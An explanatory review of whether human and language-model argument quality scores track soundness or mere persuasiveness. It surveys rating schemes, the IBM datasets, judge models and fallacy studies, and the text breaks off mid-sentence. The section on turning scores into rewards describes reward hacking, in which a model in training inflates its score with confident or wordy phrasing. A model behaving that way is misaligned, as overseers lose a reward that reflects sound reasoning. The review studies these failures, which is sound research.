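# Do argument quality scores reward persuasiveness over soundness?

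## What is an argument quality score, and what would it mean for it to measure soundness?

An argument quality score is a number, or a place in a ranking, that expresses how good an argument is. It can come from people, from a model trained on people's ratings, or from a general-purpose language model prompted to act as a judge. Researchers in computational argumentation, which studies how software can find, write and assess arguments, collected the first large sets of scores in the 2010s. They intended them for argument search engines, writing tutors and debating systems such as IBM's Project Debater. Developers of language models have since used the scores to compare models, and sometimes to train them.

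In all of these uses somebody relies on the number without rereading the argument, so it matters what the number responds to. Consider a case for lowering the speed limit around a town's schools, written first plainly and then with more polish:

> A pedestrian hit by a car at 20 miles per hour is much less likely to die than one hit at 30. Many children walk to school along these streets, and most drivers slow down at least a little when a speed limit drops. So lowering the limit from 30 to 20 would probably make the walk to school safer.

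> No parent should have to bury a child for the sake of somebody's commute. The next town lowered its speed limit last spring, and not one child has died on its roads since. The lesson could not be clearer: lower limits save lives. The only people who still object are those who put their own convenience first. We must lower ours now.

The plain version gives true reasons and draws a modest conclusion from them. The polished version infers a cause from sequence alone, although a small town will most likely go a year without a child dying on its roads at any speed limit. It also dismisses its opponents because of their motives. A resident deciding how to vote should want the plain version to score higher, but a campaign manager with thirty seconds of local radio might choose the polished one and could correctly call it good.

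### Soundness, cogency and effectiveness

Logicians have the strictest standard for soundness. A deductive argument is valid if its premises cannot be true while its conclusion is false, and it is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* article gives an example of a valid argument with false premises: all toasters are made of gold, and everything made of gold is a time machine, so all toasters are time machines.

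The plain speed-limit argument, on the other hand, is not valid, because drivers could slow down and the walk could still become more dangerous, for example if traffic moved to a side street without a pavement. Most good everyday arguments have the same gap, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* entry covers several kinds. A forecast of heavy rain is a good reason to take an umbrella, though the forecast may be wrong. In a murder case, a witness, a ballistics report and a threatening e-mail can together make guilt likely without proving it. A doctor who infers the illness that best explains a patient's symptoms uses a form of argument that, at face value, is a textbook fallacy. Philosophers call such arguments defeasible, meaning that new information can overturn the conclusion without showing any premise to be false. One can always make a defeasible argument valid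 by adding a premise such as "if all this is so, the walk will be safer", but that only moves the doubt from the inference to the new premise.

The usual standard for defeasible arguments is cogency. *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) takes this standard from informal logic. An argument is cogent if its premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and together sufficient to draw it. The premises need to be acceptable rather than true because it is often unclear whether a premise is true. Research on everyday arguments therefore needs a wider sense of soundness, in which an argument is sound if its premises are acceptable and actually support its conclusion.

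Wachsmuth's group made cogency part of a scheme with 15 rating dimensions, on which much later work has drawn. One dimension is overall quality. The rest fall under three headings:

| Aspect | Main dimension | What it requires | Parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Cogency | Acceptable premises that are relevant and sufficient for the conclusion | Acceptability, relevance and sufficiency of the premises |
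| Rhetoric | Effectiveness | Persuading the target audience of the author's stance, or strengthening agreement with it | Credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriateness, arrangement |
| Dialectic | Reasonableness | Helping to resolve the issue in a way the audience accepts | Acceptability to the audience, relevance to the issue, rebuttal of foreseeable objections |

Effectiveness is a rater's judgement of an argument's power to persuade, while persuasiveness is that power itself, which researchers measure by changes of belief, votes or ratings. The two can differ because the rater is partly guessing how other people would react. A fallacy is a recognised pattern of argument that gives its conclusion less support than it seems to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Mark Battersby and Sharon Bailin's account, in which fallacies have more persuasive power than their value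 as evidence merits. If that is right, a score that follows persuasive power overrates fallacies by definition.

Cogency is the rating closest to soundness, but an argument can score high on cogency with a false premise. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues, 2024) quotes the expert raters' guidelines, under which a premise is acceptable if the rater sees no reason to disbelieve it. An invented statistic passes that test whenever the rater does not know the subject.

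To measure soundness, a score would have to fall when someone replaces a true premise with a false one or breaks the link between premise and conclusion, and stay roughly the same when someone changes only the wording. A score that merely tends to be higher for sound arguments meets a weaker standard. That may be good enough for sorting forum posts, but it is less reassuring when people have a reason to tailor their arguments to the score.

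### Ratings, pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

The simplest way to score an argument is to ask people to rate it. For the 15-dimension scheme, three experts rated 320 arguments from debate websites on every dimension, using a scale of 1 to 3. Lauscher, Ng and colleagues (2020), in *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic*, kept only the three main dimensions and overall quality, widened the scale to five points, and had linguists and crowd workers rate 5,285 texts from question-and-answer forums, debate forums and restaurant reviews. Absolute ratings rely on raters interpreting a text and using the scale in the same way, and often they do neither. For example, three linguists rated the effectiveness of one pilot text, a possibly ironic defense of censorship, at 1, 5 and 2.

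Alternatively, raters see two arguments and pick the better one. This is easier for them and tends to give more consistent data, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of arguments: 100 arguments make 4,950 pairs. In practice raters see a sample of the pairs, and a statistical model turns their choices into one number per argument. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, applied to comparisons by language models. Each argument *i* has a positive strength γᵢ, and the probability that a judge prefers *i* to *j* is

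P(i beats j) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

Suppose judges prefer the polished speed-limit argument to the plain one three times out of four, and the plain one to a garbled third version two times out of three. If the garbled version has strength 1, the plain one has strength 2, because 2/(2 + 1) is two thirds, and the polished one has strength 6, because 6/(6 + 2) is three quarters. The model also predicts that the polished version would beat the garbled one with probability 6/7, or about 86%, although nobody has compared those two.

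Only the ratios between strengths matter here. Strengths of 60, 20 and 10 would fit the same choices, so the scale has no zero point, and the best argument in a bad set can get the same number as the best in a good set. The strengths also don't show why the judges chose as they did. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains that the fitted number represents whatever aspects of a response the judges happened to use. In the example, the polished argument has three times the strength of the plain one, which correctly summarizes the votes.

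### The question put to IBM's annotators

Much of the later work on scoring uses datasets from IBM Research. *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (Toledo, Gretz and colleagues, 2019) describes about 6,300 short arguments gathered for Speech by Crowd, a service that builds a narrative from arguments that many people submit. *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (Gretz, Friedman and colleagues, 2019) describes a later set of 30,497 arguments on 71 topics, with ten annotators for each argument.

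Both teams asked annotators the same yes-or-no question: "Disregarding your own opinion on the topic, would you recommend a friend preparing a ..." In the earlier dataset, an argument's score is the share of annotators who said yes.

This question is about usefulness to a friend who has already picked a side and needs material for it. The wording does not direct the annotator to check whether a premise is true or whether the conclusion follows. An annotator who notices a fallacy but expects the audience to miss it can honestly answer yes. Soundness can still affect the answer indirectly, since a considerate person would not recommend a claim that the other side can easily refute, but whether it does depends on the annotator. Toledo and colleagues said they wanted quality judged in the context of a persuasive speech, and they expected annotators to favour efficient phrasing and penalise typos.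 Their pairwise task did not test soundness any more directly, because it had annotators choose the argument that "most people" would prefer.

Gretz and colleagues' examples fit this reading. "The interest rates are too high and trap people in debt", offered as a reason to ban payday loans, got the maximum score of 1. It is clear, on topic and true of many borrowers, but it gives no evidence and does not explain why a ban would be better than an alternative such as a cap on rates. The 210-character limit leaves little room for that. A misspelled plea for student loan subsidies that more or less restated the topic got 0.05.

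Annotators mostly did not agree on the answer. Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. On the recommendation question, the average kappa was 0.1 in the first dataset and 0.12 in the second. Carelessness probably doesn't explain this, because the same annotators reached 0.69 and 0.83 when marking which side each argument took. Agreement was also much higher, at 0.42, when annotators chose between two arguments, but Toledo's team had selected pairs whose individual scores differed by at least 0.2, which makes agreement easier.

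The average of many people's ratings can be informative even when any two of them disagree. When Gretz's team split the ten annotators into two groups of five, the two groups' scores correlated at 0.42. With the Spearman–Brown correction for panel size, that implies a reliability of about 0.59 for all ten. This is moderate, and it doesn't show what the annotators agreed on, which could be how well an argument would go down with an audience rather than whether it was sound.

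The second dataset combines votes in a way that favours consensus even more. Gretz and colleagues weighted each vote by the annotator's reliability, defined as their average kappa with other annotators. Suppose seven annotators with a reliability of 0.15 say yes and three with a reliability of 0.05 say no. The weighted score is 1.05/1.20, or 0.875, where a plain average would give 0.70. It is sensible to discount people who click at random, but this weighting would also discount a minority who kept noticing weak reasoning that everyone else overlooked.

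The IBM scores are still related to logical quality. Gretz's team had three experienced annotators, who did not know the scores, rate 100 of the arguments on ten of the scheme's 15 dimensions. The top fifth did better than the bottom fifth on every dimension tested, including cogency, with the largest gaps in relevance to the issue (0.72 on a three-point scale) and effectiveness (0.64). The team left out emotional appeal and credibility, so the comparison cannot show how much those contributed. For an older collection, Ivan Habernal and Iryna Gurevych had crowd workers choose the more convincing of two arguments, and Wachsmuth and colleagues argue that those labels really reflect rhetorical effectiveness.

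### Models as scorers

Once enough human scores exist, a model can learn to predict them. Gretz's team trained BERT, a 2018 language model, on the IBM scores, and its predictions correlated with the human scores at 0.52 on topics left out of its training data. The model is trained to predict which arguments people would recommend for a speech, because that is what the annotators were asked.

A user can ask a prompted language model a different question. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 an issue, a stance, an argument and the definition of one dimension, and asked for a rating of high, medium, low or "cannot judge". Repeated runs of the same model agreed with each other far more than people did, with Krippendorff's alpha (an agreement measure related to kappa) between 0.73 and 0.99, against 0.40 for experts and 0.37 for students. Three runs of one model are more like one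 person answering three times than like three people, so this agreement is less impressive than it sounds. The ratings also changed with the prompt. GPT-3.5 gave mostly medium ratings under the experts' definitions and more high ratings under simplified ones.

Newer work uses the same approach. Ocampo and colleagues had 12 open-weight models choose between arguments on logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality, and the best model, Llama-70B, reached a kappa of 0.493 with the human choices. That score is hard to interpret because only one crowd worker judged each pair, so we don't know how often two people would have agreed. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) uses a GPT-4o judge to rate "logical quality" from 1 to 5. The judge is told to ignore a response's stance and assess whether the reasoning supports the recommendation. This criterion is much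 closer to soundness than the IBM question, though an argument with false premises can still meet it.

### How a score becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a model's answers and developers fit a reward model to the choices. They usually use Bradley–Terry again, writing each answer's strength as γ = eʳ, where *r* is the reward model's score. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how training raises the score of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The developers then train the language model to produce answers with a high *r*, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the starting model. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model judge makes the comparisons instead of people.

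*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) trained a small Gemma-4 model on its own judgments of argument quality. The model wrote eight arguments about a moral dilemma, then compared all 28 pairs in both orders with a prompt built on the 15-dimension scheme. Its overall preferences became the training reward. To check the judge, the paper compared its verdicts with the IBM scores. When the judge picked the same winner in both orders, it agreed with the human scores 78.5% of the time. So the evidence that this judge "rates argument quality like human annotators" is largely evidence that it agrees with people about what a friend should put in a speech.

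Any such set-up risks reward hacking, which *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) defines as improving a measured objective by exploiting its gaps or quirks instead of improving the intended outcome. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists wordiness and flattery among the common forms in language models. Reward hacking can happen even with a scorer that tests well. Suppose the confident arguments in the original pool usually also have better reasons. A scorer that responds only to confidence will then look accurate in tests on that pool. A model in training can raise its reward just by sounding more confident, and as it does, the correlation that made the scorer look accurate disappears.

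The Gemma experiment shows some of the signs. Of all the stylistic features the team tracked, the reward most favoured words like "must" and "should", and their use rose by about one standard deviation over training. The model's verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas became less sensitive to the order of the options, flipping in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3%. But its accuracy at picking the right moral for a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. The drop and the model are both small, and choosing a fable's moral is only a rough test of sound reasoning. Still, the result on this test went against the initial hypothesis of De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues that rewarding better arguments would produce better judgement.

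## Do sound arguments and persuasive arguments turn out to be the same ones?

If well-supported arguments were also the persuasive ones, it would hardly matter which property a score followed. The expert ratings behind the 15-dimension scheme suggest that the two tend to go together. Across 304 texts from debate websites, the experts' scores for cogency and effectiveness correlated at 0.81. Overall quality correlated about equally with cogency (0.84) and effectiveness (0.81).

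Even with a correlation of 0.81, the more effective argument is not always the more cogent one. If both sets of scores followed a bell curve, the more effective of two randomly chosen arguments would be the less cogent one about 20% of the time.

The experts' effectiveness scores correlated more strongly with cogency than with any of the five qualities that the scheme lists as parts of effectiveness. Those five correlations were 0.54 for arrangement, 0.48 for credibility, and between 0.31 and 0.35 for clarity, appropriateness and emotional appeal. Part of this difference is an artefact, because most texts got the middle score for emotional appeal, and scores that vary so little can't correlate strongly with anything. Good reasons may also persuade people, at least when those people are argumentation researchers, as the three experts were. Or each expert may have formed one impression of a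 text and scored it similarly on all the broad scales, which psychologists call a halo effect. The last two explanations both predict a high correlation between cogency and effectiveness, so we can't use the correlations to tell which is right.

### One impression or two?

Asking about each dimension in a separate task can reduce copying. Gienapp, Stein and colleagues (2020) did this in *Efficient Pairwise Annotation of Argument Quality*, although their main aim was to make annotation cheaper. Crowd workers compared pairs drawn from 1,271 debate-portal arguments, judging in separate tasks which text had the better logical structure, which had the better style of speech, and which would be more useful in a debate. The team turned these choices into scores with a Bradley–Terry model that allows ties, and the logical and rhetorical scores correlated at 0.63.

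We would expect the drop from 0.81 if copying had inflated the experts' figure, but the drop could have other causes. Only one worker judged each pair, and random error in scores lowers correlations. "Style of speech" is also a narrower idea than effectiveness.

Gienapp and colleagues also found that a single statistical component accounts for 73% of the variation in the three scores, and they suggest that it represents a hidden overall quality. This adds little to the correlations themselves, because when the pairwise correlations of three scores average 0.6, the main component will account for about (1 + 2 × 0.6)/3, or 73%, of the variation, whatever the cause. The cause could even be length, since each score correlated with word count at about 0.64. Holding word count constant would lower the correlation between logic and rhetoric from 0.63 to about 0.37, though this probably corrects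 too much, because giving more reasons takes more words.

Some evidence suggests that raters separate the two properties. Lauscher and colleagues trained a model on IBM's speech-recommendation scores and ran it on their own corpus. In debate posts, its predictions correlated at 0.38 with effectiveness ratings and 0.27 with cogency ratings. The gap was smaller but in the same direction in answers from question-and-answer forums (0.43 against 0.37) and in restaurant reviews (0.20 against 0.15). If raters had based both ratings on a single impression, the two correlations should have been about equal. However, the debate ratings are unreliable. Krippendorff's alpha between the linguists and the crowd on those posts was 0.14 for cogency and 0.11 for effectiveness, so it isn't clear that the ratings measured either property well.

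### Formal winners and crowd favourites

In all of these corpora, both numbers come from raters' impressions. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) replaces one of the two with a rule. On its platform, PERSUASIO, two speakers debate under a formal system that argumentation theorist Henry Prakken published in 2006. A speaker can make a claim, ask why, give reasons, ask a question, concede a point or retract one, and the software tracks what each speaker is committed to. A speaker loses by conceding the opponent's opening claim or retracting their own. A debate with no loser after 40 turns, or after 30 minutes if a human took part, is a draw.

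The 22 debaters were 13 computer science students and nine model configurations. GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium each took part in three forms: alone, as a team of agents that drafted possible replies and picked the most persuasive, and as the same team with access to a database of political arguments. They held 192 debates about government intervention in British healthcare, immigration and welfare. Of these, 144 were between models, 36 between a human and a model, and 12 between humans.

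For the second measure, 3,234 crowd workers made 9,702 judgements. For each judgement, a worker compared two four-turn excerpts from different debates and chose the one with the more persuasive arguments. The speakers being compared took the same political side. Individual workers agreed little (alpha = 0.188), but groups divided by sex and by politics produced nearly the same overall ranking. Robinson and colleagues then fitted one Bradley–Terry model to the debate results and another to the crowd's choices.

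The crowd ranked all nine model configurations above every human. The formal ranking put a student first and the crowd's two favourites, the GPT-4o and Grok teams with the database, 13th and 14th. The two rankings put 38.1% of all pairs of debaters in opposite orders (a distance of 0.381), compared with an average of 50% for unrelated rankings. Alpha between the two rankings, using a version of the measure for ranks, was 0.410.

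The paper describes humans as competitive on the formal measure, but its ranking only weakly supports this. The formal top ten includes six humans according to the text but five according to the table. Since 13 of the 22 debaters were human, a random order would put about six in the top ten. Humans also took all the bottom eight places. The average formal rank was 8 for the model configurations and about 14 for the humans, so the models were ahead on both measures, though by less on the formal one.

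The crowd's ranking and the ranking under the rules diverge more clearly within each group, humans and models. They put 39 of the 78 pairs of humans in opposite orders, the half that unrelated rankings would produce on average, and 22 of the 36 pairs of model configurations. All of their overall agreement comes from both tending to place models above humans.

Noise could produce the same pattern. Each student's formal rank is based on only five or six debates, many pairs of debaters never met, and Robinson and colleagues ran no significance tests. Plain Mistral Medium, which came second in the formal ranking, never faced a human. The crowd also read four turns at a time, while the formal result depended on the whole debate.

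A bigger problem is that winning the formal debate is weak evidence of having argued more soundly. The debaters themselves decided whether they had lost, and nobody checked whether their premises were true. A debater who defends a false claim and never concedes will at worst draw, while one who honestly accepts a decisive objection loses. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that some models may be more willing to concede than others, and suggest a comparison with a neutral adjudicator. Conceding is also one way of being persuaded, so the formal ranking may partly measure how well a debater persuades an opponent, and the crowd's ranking how well it persuades onlookers. If so, the gap between the two rankings has less to do with logic than it appears.

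### Do better arguments persuade better?

Research on persuasion is more reassuring, and it measures persuasion more directly than a rater's guess about an audience does. O'Keefe (2002), in *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct*, asked whether persuaders have to choose between arguing well and winning people over. He drew on his own meta-analyses of experiments that compare two versions of a message. A positive correlation means the version in the left-hand column persuaded more.

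| Version of the message | Compared with | Studies | Correlation with persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| States its overall conclusion | Leaves it unstated | 17 | 0.10 |
| Gives a specific conclusion | Gives a general one | 18 | 0.10 |
| Names its sources | Gives the same evidence without sources | 13 | 0.07 |
| Spells out its supporting arguments | Leaves parts implicit | 18 | 0.14 |
| Refutes opposing arguments | Ignores them | 42 | 0.08 |
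| Mentions opposing arguments without refuting them | Ignores them | 65 | −0.05 |

These effects are small. If half of all listeners were persuaded overall, a correlation of 0.10 would mean that one version persuaded about 55% of its listeners and the other about 45%. But the effects mostly favour the more responsible arguer, who on this evidence loses no persuasiveness by being explicit and answering objections.

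The experiments varied the arguer's conduct, and good conduct is easier to fake than good reasons. A message can state its conclusion, name a source and rebut an objection even if the source is worthless and the objection is a caricature. O'Keefe notes that the studies of source citation typically used sources that looked good, and that the few studies of poor sources had conflicting results. The last row of the table is also more troubling than he suggests, because an arguer who admits to an objection they can't fully answer is being candid, yet seems to be less persuasive as a result. This penalty fits O'Keefe's standard because he regards an unrefuted objection as a failure to defend one's position.

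O'Keefe also reviews experiments that compare strong and weak arguments directly. Strong arguments generally persuade more, and their advantage grows when people think harder about the message, for instance because the topic affects them personally. This may explain some of the conflict between studies. Crowd workers with no stake in a topic have little reason to read closely, so their scores could understate how well sound arguments persuade people who care about it.

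However, many of these experiments are partly circular. *The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality* points out that persuasion researchers often use a pretest to choose their "strong" arguments, keeping those that prompt mostly favourable thoughts. We should expect arguments that people liked in a pretest to persuade similar people.

Hans Hoeken and others avoid the circularity by taking their criteria from argumentation theory. For example, an argument from authority is better if the expert works in the relevant field. In *Arguing about desirable consequences*, Hoeken, Timmers and Schellens had 235 people without training in argumentation rate 30 claims, each supported by an analogy, an authority or an appeal to consequences, to see how people's own standards relate to the theoretical ones. Experiments of this kind have mostly found that people are more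 likely to accept arguments that meet the criteria, though not in every group of participants.

In interviews, Schellens, Šorm and colleagues had laypeople rank arguments from strongest to weakest and explain their choices. The explanations drew on general criteria from informal logic, which suggests that untrained people have standards related to soundness. But they may not apply those standards when they score hundreds of short texts for pay.

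### Models that persuade and models that judge

A language model might be able to produce persuasive arguments without being able to tell good ones from bad. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (de Wynter and Yuan, 2025) tested both abilities on the same 51 debates, most of them between a person and a model. The evidence of persuasion is modest. Of those who debated a version of GPT-4 Turbo with formal debating rules, 11% said they had changed their position. Participants rated that version's persuasive skill 3.8 out of 5.

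Five professional annotators then marked whether each argument gave reasons, whether the reasons were consistent and relevant, and whether they strengthened the thesis. They also gave each argument points for strength and named a winner. Their average kappa was 0.86 on the questions about arguments, far above the agreement in the crowd datasets, but only 0.41 on the winner. The high agreement on the arguments suggests that people can reliably judge features close to cogency when the questions are specific and the annotators have helped refine the instructions.

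Four other models answered the same questions. GPT-4o's agreement with the annotators reached a kappa of 0.6 on whether reasons were consistent and relevant, though Phi-3.5 scored zero on several questions, so de Wynter and Yuan are too sweeping when they describe the models' agreement as near chance. The models' verdicts on the winner look worse. They picked the second speaker, usually a model, 62% of the time, while the human annotators split almost evenly between the two sides and called 24% of debates a draw. On average, the models chose the speaker they had given more points as the winner in only 55% of debates, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 35%. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, so these figures are a poor guide to current models.

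The human annotators were not fully consistent either. In 27% of debates, they named a winner other than the speaker whose arguments they had given the most points.

Ocampo and colleagues compared open-weight models using the pairs and rankings from Gienapp's team. The best model, Llama-70B, produced rankings that correlated with the crowd's at 0.474 for logic, 0.476 for rhetoric and 0.469 for dialectic. On individual pairs, it matched the worker's choice about logic 53% of the time, while always answering "A" would have matched 48%. The kappa of 0.493 also overstates the model's agreement, since random answers scored 0.29 by the same calculation and should score about zero on a measure corrected for chance.

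Llama-70B's nearly identical results on the three questions could mean that it judges all three properties equally well, or that it applies the same overall preference to every question. One way to check would be to compare its logic ranking with the crowd's rhetoric ranking. If that match is as close as the match with the crowd's logic ranking, asking the model specifically about logic has gained nothing.

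## Do people and language models give high scores to fallacious or false arguments?

Correlations between ratings are only indirect evidence of how a judge treats bad reasoning. Giving judges arguments with a known flaw is a more direct test, but studies that do this measure three different things: whether judges can name the flaw, whether they give the argument a low score, and whether it persuades them. For example, the polished speed-limit argument credits the next town's new limit with a year in which no child died, a flaw that textbooks call false cause. A resident might give the argument a low score without being able to name the flaw, and might still vote for the lower limit because of it.

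Identifying fallacies is hard even for specialists. For *CoCoLoFA*, Yeh, Wan and Huang (2024) had crowd workers write 7,706 comments on news articles, some with an assigned fallacy and some without. Two linguists with doctorates labelled 237 of them. Their agreement averaged a kappa of 0.47 across the categories, and they mostly disagreed about whether a comment contained a fallacy at all. *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025) reports that emotional framing makes people worse at detecting fallacies. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports that labels showing whether a person or an AI wrote a comment bias people's judgements more than models'.

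However, people can give a fallacy a low score without knowing what it is. In *The (Un)Reasonableness Of Ad Hominem Fallacies* (1998), 92 Dutch secondary school pupils rated how reasonable the replies in 48 short dialogues were. None had heard of the argumentum ad hominem, which attacks a person instead of their claim, but they rated similar attacks consistently (alpha = 0.75).

### How people score fallacies

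That experiment was the first of about 50 in a project covering 24 types of fallacy. *The extended pragma-dialectical argumentation theory empirically interpreted* (van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels, 2011) summarises the results. Participants rated the last reply in each dialogue from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable), and some replies contained no fallacy.

| Type of reply | Fallacious version | Sound counterpart |
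|---|---|---|
| Threat of physical violence | 2.04 | 5.64 |
| Appeal to ignorance | 2.56 | 5.56 |
| Appeal to popularity | 2.77 | 5.88 |
| Direct personal attack | 2.91 | 5.29 |
| Slippery slope | 3.31 | 5.31 |
| "You do it too" | 4.45 | 5.29 |
| Imitation of a reduction to absurdity | 3.92 | 4.39 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the last. A reduction to absurdity rejects a claim because it leads to an absurd result. Lay readers gave genuine arguments of this kind little credit and also failed to recognize the imitations.

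Rudeness alone does not explain the low scores for fallacious attacks. In one of the sound dialogues, A says his scientific integrity is impeccable, and B replies that nobody will believe him because he has twice tampered with his results. This reply is as harsh as any of the fallacious attacks, but it is sound because A's record is relevant to his integrity. Sound replies of this kind averaged 5.29. Replications in Britain, Germany, Spain and Indonesia found the same pattern.

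In another experiment, 56 pupils rated personal attacks and predicted how friends or relatives would rate them. The predictions did not differ significantly from the pupils' own ratings. This is mildly reassuring about IBM's question, because annotators who spot a fallacy and expect listeners to spot it too have a reason not to recommend the argument for a speech.

These were clear-cut fallacies on neutral topics, though. In *Susceptibility to poor arguments*, Marin, Lindeman and Svedholm-Häkkinen (2024) asked 1,325 Finns to rate how well justified they found 50 fallacious arguments on subjects such as euthanasia and immigration. About four in five participants had at least some university education. The average rating was 2.32 on a scale of 1 to 5, ranging from 1.71 for personal attacks to 2.67 for slippery slopes, so the typical fallacy got a poor score but not the lowest one. The study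 used strong arguments only as filler, so it doesn't measure how much lower people rate bad arguments than good ones.

Few experiments collect ordinary crowd quality ratings for matched fallacious and sound arguments. The reasonableness experiments are the closest substitute, but their participants judge what is permissible in a discussion. That question draws attention to flaws much more than asking whether an argument would be useful in a speech, so these experiments probably overstate how much a fallacy would lower a typical quality score.

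An argument can also score lower without being less persuasive. Younis (2026), in *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success*, studied the straw man, a distortion of an opponent's position that makes it easier to attack. Participants read exchanges about which of two charities should get a donation. The second speaker restated the first speaker's case accurately, misrepresented it or skipped it, then gave the same argument for the other charity in every version. Misrepresentation lowered ratings of the reply's reasonableness by about 0.7 points out of 7. In a separate group of 200 people, it had no measurable effect on how persuasive they found the speaker or which charity they would choose. Persuasiveness ratings differed by 0.03 points between misrepresenting the case and skipping it, with a standard error of 0.12, so a drop as large as the one in reasonableness is unlikely.

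Those participants weren't necessarily making a mistake. The argument for the other charity was just as good after a straw man, so they could disapprove of the speaker's conduct and still accept the argument. Other results are harder to excuse. Younis describes an earlier experiment by Bizer and colleagues in which a straw man made a political candidate more popular, but only among readers who thought the candidate was running in a distant state. Like those readers, crowd workers who score arguments on topics that don't affect them have little at stake.

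### How models score flawed arguments

There is less evidence on whether fallacies lower the scores that models give. *ArgBench* (2026) includes a test in which three open-weight models rated the reasonableness of online comments containing personal attacks. Their F1 scores (an accuracy measure on which 1 is perfect) were only about 0.08 to 0.28. Some of the low F1 scores had little to do with judgement, because one model, Qwen3-32b, did not finish its reasoning on 76% of the benchmark's quality-assessment items.

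The evidence is clearer for false arguments. In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), persuasive wording often led model graders to give inflated marks to wrong mathematics solutions, and all 14 graders tested were susceptible. Consulting several models may not help if they share this weakness, because they can agree that a reply is convincing even when the evidence does not support it. In *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026), model judges rated replies in debates where the debater could look up evidence. Their consensus differed most from the official results on the criterion that covers factual accuracy and support from evidence.

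### Do fallacies change a model's answer?

Researchers have more often measured whether a fallacious argument changes a model's position. *How Susceptible are LLMs to Logical Fallacies?* (Payandeh, Pluth and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test, LOGICOM, run on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023. A persuader model argued for each of 200 claims on controversial topics for up to ten rounds, either unaided or with a second model rewriting its replies to include fallacies. GPT-3.5 ended up accepting 37% of the claims with the added fallacies and 29% without them. For GPT-4 the figures were 67% and 37%. These are relative increases of about 28% and 81%, which don't match the 41% and 69% in the paper's abstract.

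The extra rewriting doesn't explain the difference for GPT-4. When the second model gave fair, logical help instead, it succeeded where the fallacious helper failed on only 0.83% of claims, while the reverse happened on 28%. But the fallacious helper's instructions also allowed it to use false information, so invented facts may explain some of its success. The topics also had no right answers, so a model that changes its answer on whether declawing cats should be legal hasn't necessarily made an error.

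In *Truth or Sophistry?*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) fixed the second problem by using LoFa, a benchmark of 1,952 questions with checkable answers. One question is which element is most abundant in the Earth's crust (oxygen). For each question, language models wrote about ten arguments for a wrong answer, each with a different fallacy. For example, one argument for silicon makes a hasty generalisation from the fact that sand is mostly silicon dioxide.

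The tested model first answers the question unprompted. If it is right, the tester asserts the false claim without giving reasons, to screen out cases where a bare assertion is enough. If the model still doesn't adopt the wrong answer, the tester presents up to three fallacious arguments and repeats the question after each one. The benchmark's measure, logical fallacy resistance after *k* arguments, is

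LFR@k = (cases with no wrong answer after k arguments) / (cases that reached the argument stage)

A model that expresses uncertainty counts as resisting. If a model reaches the argument stage in 80 cases and has switched to the wrong answer in 20 of them by the third argument, its LFR@3 is 60/80, or 75%. The table gives LFR@3 in percent, averaged over the ten fallacies, for each of the four question sets.

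| Model | Natural Questions 1 | Natural Questions 2 | BoolQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45 | 73 | 62 | 67 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 60 | 80 | 65 | 76 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 70 | 83 | 74 | 82 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 48 | 73 | 66 | 75 |
| GPT-4 | 71 | 91 | 91 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90 | 94 | 79 | 94 |

These models abandoned a correct answer in 6% to 55% of cases. Larger Llama models resisted better on average, but not against every fallacy. Against equivocation, which exploits a word's double meaning, the 70B model did worse than the 8B model on three of the four sets, and even the 405B model kept its correct answer in only 19% to 37% of cases. GPT-4 was weakest against appeals to authority, keeping its answer in 39% of cases on the first set but 71% to 79% on the others. Prompting GPT-4 to reason step by step on the first set raised its resistance to straw men from 61.5% to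 74.7%, but slightly lowered its resistance to appeals to authority.

It is less clear that the fallacies changed the answers. A model playing a "pseudoscientist" supplied the argument writers with invented facts, such as a claim that silicon traps oxygen in "ghost orbitals" and so makes oxygen look more common than it is. A model that accepts this claim and reasons correctly from it will give the wrong answer without falling for a fallacy. Shen and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include arguments that use the same invented facts without fallacies, so it can't separate the effect of the fallacies from the effect of the invented facts. In terms of cogency, LoFa may test whether models accept bad premises as much as whether they notice that the premises don't support the conclusion.

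All six models also date from 2024 or earlier. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models and reasoning models were less easily persuaded, so current models may well do better. In LoFa, nobody replied to the fallacious arguments, whereas an opponent in a debate would.

In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) had a judge compare two arguments, a set-up closer to ordinary scoring. One model explained the correct answer to a TruthfulQA question in neutral language, and another argued forcefully and emotionally for a false answer. A third model from the same family then picked one answer as correct and gave its confidence. Five open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters took all three roles in turn.

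The study's main measure weights each error by the judge's confidence, *c*:

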